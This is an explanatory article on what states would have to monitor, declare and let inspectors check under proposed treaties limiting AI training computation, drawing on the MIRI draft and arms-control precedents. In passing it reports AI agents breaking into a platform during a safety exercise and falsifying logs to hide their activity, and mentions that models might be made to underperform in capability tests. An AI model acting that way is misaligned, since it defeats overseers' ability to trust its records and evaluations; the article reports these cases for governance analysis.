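# Monitoring obligations of states under an AI treaty

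## What monitoring under an AI treaty means

In a treaty on AI development, states agree to limit how large or how capable AI systems may become. A state legally bound by the treaty is called a state party. It must keep the companies, laboratories and agencies under its control within the limit, and give the other parties grounds to believe that it does so. Its monitoring obligations specify what it must watch, what it must report and whom it must let in to check the reports. Arms control treaties have contained such obligations for decades, but for AI they exist only in drafts. Most of these drafts rely on the fact that the most capable models currently need a great deal of specialised and expensive hardware.

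### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It consists largely of parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers or more, which determine the model's output for a given input. Developers set these parameters in a training run, in which the model processes a very large body of text and other data in batches. After each batch, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to bring the output a little closer to the target. The term "training run" also covers later computations that change a model, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure reinforces whatever scored well. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions.

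Both activities need AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after the H100 chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Operators install AI chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections. Large training runs need fast connections because they use many chips that have to exchange results continually.

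The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in it, each one an addition or multiplication. Multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds gives an estimate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40% of its rated maximum, one chip would need more than 300 years for that run, and 10,000 chips would need less than 12 days.

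This arithmetic is why treaty drafters focus on hardware. The UN (2025) points out that computing power at this scale is measurable and, because it fills large buildings, detectable. It is also "excludable": a supplier can withhold a chip, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. The same approach works much less well for small and mobile systems. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to any detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. Even in data centres, developers get more capability from the same number of operations as algorithms and data improve, so a treaty that monitored only chips would become less restrictive over time without anyone breaking it.

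### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about an activity that a treaty covers. Verification is judging, from that information and any other evidence, whether a party complies. Enforcement is the other parties' response to a finding of non-compliance. For example, the owner of a data centre might state that it runs only inference. Metering its power use and having inspectors note the serial numbers of its chips would be monitoring. Deciding whether these records fit the owner's statement would be verification. Demanding an explanation, halting chip deliveries or imposing economic sanctions would be enforcement.

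The bodies that check existing arms control treaties divide these tasks in different ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, a system of reports, measurements and inspections meant to show that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. States declare their material and facilities, and the agency's inspectors compare these declarations with what they count, weigh and sample on site.

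The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons oversaw the destruction of its members' declared stockpiles, and it inspects industrial plants that handle chemicals of concern. A member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member's territory.

The nuclear test-ban organisation runs a worldwide network of stations that record seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive traces. It sends the data and its analysis to member states, which judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

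The test-ban organisation monitors and leaves governments to judge compliance, while the IAEA draws its own conclusions about states every year. An AI treaty could follow either pattern. Scher and colleagues propose a mixture, in which a technical body coordinates verification and the United States and China each keep the means to check compliance independently. They choose this because the two countries lack trust in each other. That seems a good reason, since neither government is likely to rely for its security on the findings of an international staff it does not control. The drawback is that the two may disagree about the same records, with no higher body to settle the dispute.

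Enforcement measures in their proposal range from export controls on chips, through sanctions and visa bans, to the disruption of a forbidden project. Because suppliers can withhold chips, a treaty could make continued supply depend on a state's record of compliance. But the UN also notes that this ability to withhold chips makes computing power contested, since some countries already restrict exports of key hardware. A state subject to such controls may see a monitoring scheme as another tool of its rival.

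### What a state owes for its companies

Treaties bind states, but companies do much of the frontier development, so a state has both domestic and international duties. It needs laws that oblige developers and data-centre operators to report, and a national authority to collect these reports, follow them up and deal with the international body. It also submits declarations, which are formal reports of its facilities, chips or activities, for the other parties to check. The compute-cap treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023 includes both kinds of duty. Each party would regulate and monitor AI development on its territory, report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, and negotiate a protocol under which independent evaluators could investigate inside its borders.

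A state needs domestic reporting rules before it can report to other states. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said of the planned US-China channel for AI incidents that both governments would need rules making their own companies report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). The same holds for chips and training runs, because a government cannot declare what it has no legal power to find out. But domestic law is not enough, because a state might police its companies strictly and still refuse foreign inspectors, leaving the other parties with only its word.

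Suppose that, without its government's knowledge, a company rents chips from several data centres under different names, keeps each rental below the size at which the government requires registration, and completes a training run above the treaty's limit. Whether the state has broken the treaty depends on the kind of duty it accepted.

Under a duty of result, a state breaches the treaty if a prohibited training run takes place on its territory, because it promised that none would. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 comes close to this model, since it makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space even when private companies carry them out. Under a duty of care, which lawyers also call due diligence, a breach depends on what the government did beforehand, including whether it outlawed such runs, set a sensible size threshold for registration, and compared rental records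 across data centres. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took this view of deep-sea mining in 2011. It held that a state which must "ensure" that its contractors follow the rules has to do its utmost but need not guarantee success in every case, and that riskier activities call for a stricter standard.

A duty of result is simpler to apply and gives a government a strong reason to look for violations. But it also discourages the government from reporting any it finds, because reporting a company's violation would mean admitting its own breach. A duty of care removes that deterrent but makes it easier to feign ignorance, and a government could let a favoured company exceed the limit while pointing to its laws and inspectors. Drafters could combine the two duties according to who acts. A state can fairly be held to a duty of result for what it controls directly,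 such as filing declarations, admitting inspectors and keeping its own laboratories within the limit. For private conduct, it would owe a duty of care and a strict duty to stop and report any violation it discovers. The Miotti and Wasil text does not settle which duty applies. It obliges parties to prohibit development above the limit, which could mean either passing a law or making sure that nobody breaks it, and it uses the phrase "appropriate measures" for enforcement, which is the language of a duty of care.

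Sometimes the company may not know either. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) built with models from the American developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise in 2026. The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If a government bases its reports on company records, and the company's AI systems can alter those records, reasonable care has to include rules on how developers keep logs and who can change them.

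### The main proposals

Proposed treaties differ in what they would forbid, and therefore in what a state would have to show. Miotti and Wasil would ban AI development above a set amount of training computation, with stricter oversight in a band below it. They aim to prevent catastrophe from systems that nobody can yet control. Their short text leaves most of the checking to an international agency that the parties would negotiate later.

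Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, work out the same basic idea in far more detail. Their text of November 2025, referred to here as the MIRI draft, would postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, potentially for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones, monitor their use and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues argue that both countries have to take part because an American pause alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They believe the scheme would have been technically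 sufficient if states had adopted it at the time of writing, but concede that the political will does not exist, that better algorithms could weaken the scheme, and that verification could leak sensitive information.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and offers a milder one, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty of March 2025. Two of the three authors work at the Existential Risk Observatory. Under their treaty, development above a computing threshold could continue if it passed audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risk proved unacceptable. Inspectors would have a harder job than if they only had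 to count computing operations, which is comparatively mechanical. The paper itself describes testing models for dangerous abilities as an immature science.

The newest of the four, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled Plan A, is a story about an imagined agreement between the American and Chinese governments that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) dates it to 9 July 2026 and lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the aim is roughly a decade of slower, transparent development, to allow time to solve the technical safety problems and to keep power from concentrating in a few hands. Almost all AI research would become public, while users' interactions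 with finished models would stay private. Semafor compared the political side of the plan to a fairy tale. The six authors seem to see some merit in that objection, since by Hamamoto's account they put the chance that governments carry out Plan A at between 3 and 15%.

A stricter ban can require less intrusive monitoring. To confirm that all large-scale training has stopped, inspectors mainly need to know where the chips are and that nobody is training on them. If a treaty allows some training under certain conditions, inspectors also need to know which model a developer is training, how, and with what results, which is the information that companies and governments most want to keep secret.

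As of December 2026 no state has adopted any of these proposals, and no treaty known to be in force limits AI development. Scholefield and colleagues observe that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade, in a forum where any one country can block a decision. On 21 November, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), countries there agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, which was due to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi then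 agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, the American treasury secretary told CNBC in an interview covered by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks contains that understanding, VOA noted, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Governments also disagree about what makes AI dangerous, and Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, finds the divide especially sharp between developed and developing countries.

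## Setting a limit that can be measured

A treaty can only limit AI development by reference to something inspectors can measure, and the choice of measure determines most of what a state has to monitor. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical caps, but its cap was hard to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from distant seismic readings, which vary with the local rock. The United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after both governments had accepted better methods of measurement.

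Governments care about how dangerous an AI system is, but nobody can yet measure that reliably. Most proposed limits therefore apply to something that is easier to observe and tends to increase with the danger.

### What a treaty could limit

The most common choice is a cap on training computation. Inspectors can check it without judging what the resulting model can do, but they have to find out where the AI chips are and how much of their working time went into training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as a kind of accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, outsiders confirm that the register is accurate, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

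A limit on cluster size restricts how many connected chips anyone may hold outside monitored facilities. Inspectors can check compliance by counting chips, much as they count missiles, although a count does not show what the chips are computing. Drafters combine this limit with a cap on computation, so that unmonitored hardware would take too long to reach the cap.

A capability limit would forbid models that can do specified things, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It comes closest to what worries governments, but monitoring it requires access to the models themselves, including those a company uses only internally, and testers can only examine a model once it exists. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability, but settled on computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Other proxies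 for capability look worse than computation. Scholefield and colleagues report that parameter count rises with training computation but is harder to monitor, and that there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data.

Limits on research prohibit work on certain subjects, such as more efficient training methods. Monitors would have to track people, projects and publications, and no instrument measures any of these.

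Another approach is to limit the pace of development. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" the frontier. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, objects that the word is vague enough to cover many measures. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes specific ones, written for American law but meant to be largely reusable in agreements between countries. In one version, each company would use at least 70% of its computing capacity to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

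Auditors with the access of a privileged employee would check that the customers were real and that the company was not training on their data. They would not have to decide which projects count as safety research, because the company would have to publish the code and results from that share, with limited exceptions. If it used the share to improve capabilities instead, it would fund all the work and its competitors could use the published results. Another version would let companies use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious version would cap risk itself, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month as estimated by outside assessors. AI Futures Project considers this the best regime if done well, but warns that it depends on subjective judgement and is easier for a government to abuse.

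Between states, all of these would need stronger checks, such as devices that tap a data centre's internal network, because a government can tamper with hardware in ways a company probably would not. Limits on pace also don't stop the stock of chips from growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that under AI Futures Project's Plan A, software progress would pause from about 2030 while total computing capacity grew about a hundredfold by 2033. If the deal then broke down, AI development could be much faster than if there had been no deal. AI Futures Project accepts this danger, and Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a response.

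Finally, a treaty could require states to declare large clusters or training runs without capping anything. This would warn the other parties but give them no right to stop anyone. The closest parallels are domestic. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but did not forbid them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe two more recent bills in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report regularly on catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that, without prompting, show they can speed up AI research. Under rules like these, companies can build anything they report, and monitors check whether the reports are complete and true.

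### The MIRI draft's numbers

The MIRI draft combines a computation cap with a cluster limit and restrictions on research. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers need advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which the treaty's technical body may monitor. They need no permission for runs below 10²² FLOP. The technical body could authorise exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

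Post-training, meaning any further training of a model after its initial large run, has a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. The draft counts all new training of models that predate the treaty as post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had openly released the parameters of many of them. No government can recall the released copies, but a treaty can forbid large modifications to them.

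The cluster limit is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger set of AI chips must be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a task. The last two conditions are meant to stop an owner from avoiding the limit by spreading a large cluster over several buildings.

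Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to fit the computation thresholds. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that suits AI training. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in practice, so the calculation assumes 50% utilisation:

16 chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that speed, 16 chips, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, would reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years of uninterrupted work. The cluster's owner could therefore pass the approval threshold without anyone noticing. Scher and colleagues accept this possibility because models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless.

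The two-year figure assumes that the owner has only one such cluster. Ten working together with no loss of efficiency would need about 73 days. Distributed training, in which separate clusters share one run over ordinary network connections, is not yet that efficient, but it is improving. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests several responses, including capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. He expects that a competent state might evade detection by internet providers.

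### How the thresholds compare

Scholefield and colleagues collected the thresholds in other proposals and laws, and the highest is 100,000 times the lowest. Besides Miotti and Wasil's treaty, their collection covers a draft by Tolga Bilge called the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a certification scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues, and a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI. The last column below shows the result of the same arithmetic for each threshold.

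| Proposal or law | Training computation (FLOP) | What happens above it | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Restrictions, up to a ban on development | 18 hours |
| MIRI draft | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may train | 73 days |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Regulation begins | 2 years |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | Ban | 2 years |
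| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Regulation begins | 20 years |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for the developer | 20 years |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban | 50 years |
| US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Reporting | 200 years |

The two laws set high thresholds, and the consequences of crossing them are mild: companies must file reports and take precautions. The treaty proposals set much lower thresholds. A low threshold is safer but extends monitoring to far more people. At 10²¹ FLOP, a state would have to monitor machines well below the MIRI draft's cluster limit, because 16 chips can do that much computation in less than a day.

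The MIRI draft sets its ban below the size of training runs that developers have already completed. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵. Figures for the largest recent runs are less certain because their developers seldom publish them. There is a precedent for a cap below current practice in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. AI developers, however, would keep their existing large models and lose only the right to train new ones of that size.

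### Does computation predict capability?

A cap on computation works if computation predicts what a model can do, if inspectors can count it, and if the relation between computation and capability changes slowly enough for states to base a treaty on it.

The evidence for the first premise comes from scaling laws, which describe how models tend to improve predictably as developers use more computation to train them. Scholefield and colleagues note that these are observed patterns, not laws of nature, and that their supporters treat a threshold as an "initial filter" for models that deserve a closer look. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls the relation between computation and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers hard-coded thresholds shortsighted.

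Her criticism is a stronger objection to using a computation cap as a filter than to using it as a ban. A filter should separate risky models from harmless ones, and computation does that poorly. A ban can still work if it blocks many harmless models, though their benefits are lost, but not if a developer can produce a dangerous model with less computation than the cap. At least two known methods get more capability from a small training run.

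One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. The small model can come close to the teacher's abilities with a fraction of the computation, and a cap on its training run does not count the computation used to train the teacher. Under the MIRI draft, the teachers would be existing models, so distillation would mainly spread capabilities that are already available. That is a smaller problem for a treaty meant to stop the frontier from advancing. The problem would be larger if the treaty let an international laboratory train above the cap, as Bilge proposes, because anyone with access to that laboratory's model could try to copy its abilities.

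Developers can also make a finished model more capable through heavy inference, by letting it reason for longer or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that an ability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's cap, in one that uses inference this way. The EU and US thresholds the paper surveys impose no duties on inference.

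Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of inference may also need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. This is only partly reassuring, because inspectors who check just for training would miss dangerous inference, and a frontier model that may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Ansari rates twenty methods of governing inference and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop training before it produces a dangerous model, so that inference can remain largely unrestricted.

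Existing models may already be too capable for a treaty to leave their use unlimited. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone. A year later, Fist and colleagues found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, though they were unsure how much this would speed up gains in capabilities. If models can do a large share of AI research, a treaty that doesn't limit their use would let developers use them to look for better training methods.

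### Can inspectors count it?

Counting operations is simpler than testing capabilities, but "operation" has to be defined carefully. Chips can perform the same calculation with 16-bit numbers or, faster, with less precise 8-bit numbers. The MIRI draft counts either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Otherwise a developer could argue that an 8-bit operation is only half an operation, and perform twice as many under the same cap.

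The start and end of a training run are harder to define. The EU AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used to train a model. The MIRI draft sets its limits for each run, and its definitions do not make clear whether successive runs on the same model are counted together. If they are not, a developer could improve an old model in many small steps, each just under 10²² FLOP and exempt from approval. Inspectors at a declared data centre might notice the sequence, but they would need a rule that made it a violation.

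Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, that means less than about 4 × 10²² FLOP, an amount the MIRI draft would allow with approval.

Reinforcement learning blurs the boundary between training and inference, because the model's attempts at a task are inference and can take much of the total computation. The MIRI draft lists reinforcement learning as training but does not state whether these attempts count towards the total. Excluding them would let a developer leave most of its computation uncounted. Counting them would require inspectors to distinguish attempts made for training from answers to customers, although the chips do nearly the same thing in both cases. AI Futures Project describes another loophole, in which an outside company generates and grades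 the attempts and sells the results back to the developer. It would close this loophole by forbidding developers to buy AI-generated data, so monitors would have to check contracts as well as chips.

### How fast the relation changes

Algorithmic progress is the gradual improvement of training methods, which lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Researchers measure it by comparing models over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, looks for newer models that match an older one with less training computation, and for gains in capability at a fixed amount of computation. Barnett cites estimates of the annual reduction in required computation that range from a factor of 3 to 60.

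Even the lowest of these rates would quickly weaken a fixed cap. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow models that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty began, more than GPT-4 is estimated to have taken. At a factor of 60 a year, the cap would allow the equivalent of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year.

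Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind current language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the lower rate. A jump like this might make a threshold too loose without the warning that steady progress would give governments.

Unmonitored hardware is the more serious problem. Governments can lower the cap on declared data centres by amending a number, but they must also lower the limit on unmonitored clusters, which means finding smaller machines. If that limit had to fall by a factor of 3 each year to give the same assurance, 16 H100-equivalents would become about 5 after one year, 2 after two and 0.6 after three. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult.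 If the trend continued, the limit would eventually cover ordinary home computers, which they doubt anyone could monitor and think it would be wrong to try.

These calculations may overstate the danger, because the estimates come from years when companies could research freely and test ideas on ever larger clusters. A treaty that restricted both would presumably slow progress, though nobody knows by how much. A cap would also hold most developers to small models, and there is little evidence on whether methods improve at the same rate for small models as for large ones. The data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contained too few starting models of widely different sizes to answer that question.

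### Keeping a limit up to date

One remedy is to slow algorithmic progress. The MIRI draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered clusters, and work on better AI chips. A research division would classify each activity as either banned or controlled, and states would have to monitor controlled activities and open them to review. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. Developers could use only methods from an approved list in any training run above 10²² FLOP, so an unfamiliar technique in such a run would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

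Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research but think it necessary, and Barnett believes any restraint lasting more than a few months will likely require some research restrictions. Restricting research is probably the hardest duty in the draft to check, since a few researchers with ordinary computers leave little for inspectors to find.

Another remedy is to change the rules in response to evidence about capability. Fist and colleagues would specify in advance which levels of automated AI research pose severe risks, and would have companies move resources away from the riskiest work once a level is passed. The MIRI draft makes more limited use of capability evidence. Its technical body would evaluate models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If they performed better than older models trained with the same amount of compute, that would suggest the thresholds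 had become too loose. This comparison depends on models performing as well as they can in tests. AI Futures Project thinks companies might deliberately make their models underperform, but that auditors could probably detect this.

In either case, somebody has to update the threshold. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year in Geneva to review it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work on thresholds Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend revisions as often as every couple of months. If progress is a factor of 3 per year, a cap reviewed annually loosens threefold between meetings. At a factor of 60, the cap's effective level would nearly double within two months. Domestic laws avoid the delay of a conference by delegating the task, as the EU does to its AI Office, but states are less willing to give an international official that power over their own industries.

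The MIRI draft tries to combine speed with government control. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General of the technical body could immediately change the computation thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it by consensus. Thirty days is fast enough even for a sudden advance. But either country could restore the looser limit by withholding its approval, and the country that had made the advance would have the most reason to do so.

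Drafters could reverse that default by having the thresholds fall on a fixed schedule unless both countries agreed to hold them. Cutting the ban's threshold by a factor of 3 each year would lower it from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Some states would refuse to sign because of this schedule. Plan A leaves the matter more open. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says the plan has plenty about making computing visible to governments, but no procedures for deciding what to do with that information.

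## What each state would declare, and when

A limit on computation is of little use to the other parties unless they know which chips a state has and what it intends to do with them. Most of that information would have to come from the state's own declarations. These are useful even to rivals who don't trust them, because they commit the state to particular facts. If a treaty requires a full register of large clusters, a state breaks the treaty by filing a register that omits one. The other parties can then prove the breach by finding the missing cluster, without having to show what its chips were computing.

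### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the treaty covers. The Congressional Research Service (2017) uses these terms to describe what the IAEA verifies about states' nuclear declarations.

If a state declares ten data centres holding 40,000 AI chips, inspectors can visit all ten and count the chips. A count of 40,000 would confirm what the state declared, but the state could still have an undeclared eleventh data centre, and the count would not help inspectors find it.

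Iraq exposed this gap by running a secret weapons programme while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA acknowledges that, until the programme was discovered, its safeguards focused mainly on what states declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which states report more and admit inspectors to more places. According to the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2020), inspectors can use this access to check for undeclared material or to resolve an inconsistency in a declaration. They must give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site.

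Checking whether a declaration is correct sometimes reveals that it is incomplete. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but samples from the declared site indicated several operations. Even with such evidence, inspectors can remain unsure for years whether a declaration is complete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and then amended its first declaration more than a dozen times as inspectors found gaps in it. Under an AI treaty, a manufacturer's sales records might reveal chips that appear in no state's register, but inspectors would still have to find the chips.

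### The first register and its updates

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, each party must submit a register of its covered clusters, those with more than 16 H100-equivalents, within 120 days of the treaty entering into force. For each cluster, the register gives the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the connections between them. Broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

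Parties would also have to move all covered clusters into declared facilities within the same 120 days. For up to four months, chips could move around a country while the other parties had no register to check them against. The draft lets the parties monitor these moves and lets the technical body demand records of who held the chips, but an earlier inventory would help.

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, requires each state to submit an initial report on its nuclear material within 30 days after the end of the month in which its agreement enters into force. The report has to describe the material as it stood on the last day of that month. START I, the American-Soviet arms reduction treaty of 1991, contained figures from September 1990, almost a year before the two governments signed it. Under an AI treaty, states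 could similarly declare a rough count of chips at signature and the serial numbers later.

After the first register, the MIRI draft requires an update at least every 90 days, which is long enough for a substantial training run. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, the number of chips needed to reach the draft's ban threshold between two updates is:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ operations per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 130 chips

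A party could bring in somewhat more than 130 chips the day after one update, complete a forbidden run and remove them before the next. Both registers would be correct and complete when the party filed them. Quarterly updates therefore work only if parties also have a separate duty to report chip movements.

The register also omits data centres that are still under construction, because they contain no chips yet. INFCIRC/153 handles the equivalent problem by requiring states to provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility. That wording led to a long dispute. The IAEA at first settled for 180 days' notice, then in 1992 asked states to report as soon as they decided to build. Iran accepted the stricter rule in 2003 and renounced it in 2007. In 2009 it disclosed a half-built enrichment plant near Qom and argued that it had not been obliged to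 report it sooner. An AI treaty would do better to tie the duty to report to a definite event, such as the approval of a grid connection above a certain size.

### Notice of chip transfers and training runs

The MIRI draft requires at least 14 days' notice of a planned transfer of AI chips, whether within a country or across a border. The technical body has to approve the transfer, and its inspectors can watch. In an international transfer, the sending and receiving states coordinate with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt, so a lost shipment should show up as a mismatch between the two governments' records. In an emergency, a party may move chips first and report as soon as practicable.

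Read literally, this duty covers every AI chip, although the draft lets owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A shop selling one graphics card that met the definition of an AI chip would have to get international approval and wait two weeks. Drafters would presumably exempt small sales, but smugglers could then split a large order into small ones. Sellers would therefore still have to record small sales so that a national authority could add them up.

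The draft requires a report before any training run above 10²² FLOP, containing all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China at the facility must then approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. They also check that the code uses only approved techniques. The technical body can agree in advance to small changes during the run, and the party must report any it makes.

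The draft sets no minimum period between the report and the start of the run. This matters little for security, since the run can't begin without approval. But inspectors also have no deadline for answering, so either government could delay the other's projects for months without formally refusing them.

A training report is also much more sensitive than a chip register, because a developer's competitors would most like to have its code and data. The draft allows review on site or through secure systems, with a log of who looked at what, and forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices. These rules protect the files better than the ideas in them, which an expert reader can remember.

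### A declaration for one data centre

The table below shows what a state might file for Harrow Point, an invented data centre, under a treaty that entered into force on 1 January 2030. The first register would be due on 1 May, and the table shows the first update, filed on 30 July. It combines the MIRI draft's cluster register with its separate training report. The operator's name, power use and current workload are additions that would make the other entries easier to check.

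| Item | Entry | What could confirm or contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Facility | Harrow Point, operated by Corvane Compute | Company and land records |
| Location | Coordinates and site plan | Satellite images, a visit |
| Chips | 2,048 H100s in 256 servers | Inspectors' count |
| Serial numbers | Attached list of 2,048 | Manufacturer's sales records |
| Connections | One network joining all servers | Inspection of cables and switches |
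| Broken chips | 12, still installed and included in the total | Inspectors' tests |
| Peak power | 3.1 megawatts | Electricity supplier's meter |
| Changes since 1 May | 64 chips received on 3 June, notice given on 16 May | Sender's notice and register |
| Current workload | Inference for business customers | Monitoring at the site |
| Planned training run | Translation model, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, using 512 chips for 14 days | Chips × speed × time |
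| Code and training data | Available at the site under supervision | Inspectors' review |

Another party could partly check the declaration without visiting. At half their rated speed, 512 chips perform about 6 × 10²³ operations in 14 days, so the estimate for the training run is plausible. But all 2,048 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in the same time, well above the ban threshold. The declaration is therefore reassuring only if inspectors can also establish what the other 1,536 chips are doing.

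### Reporting in arms control treaties

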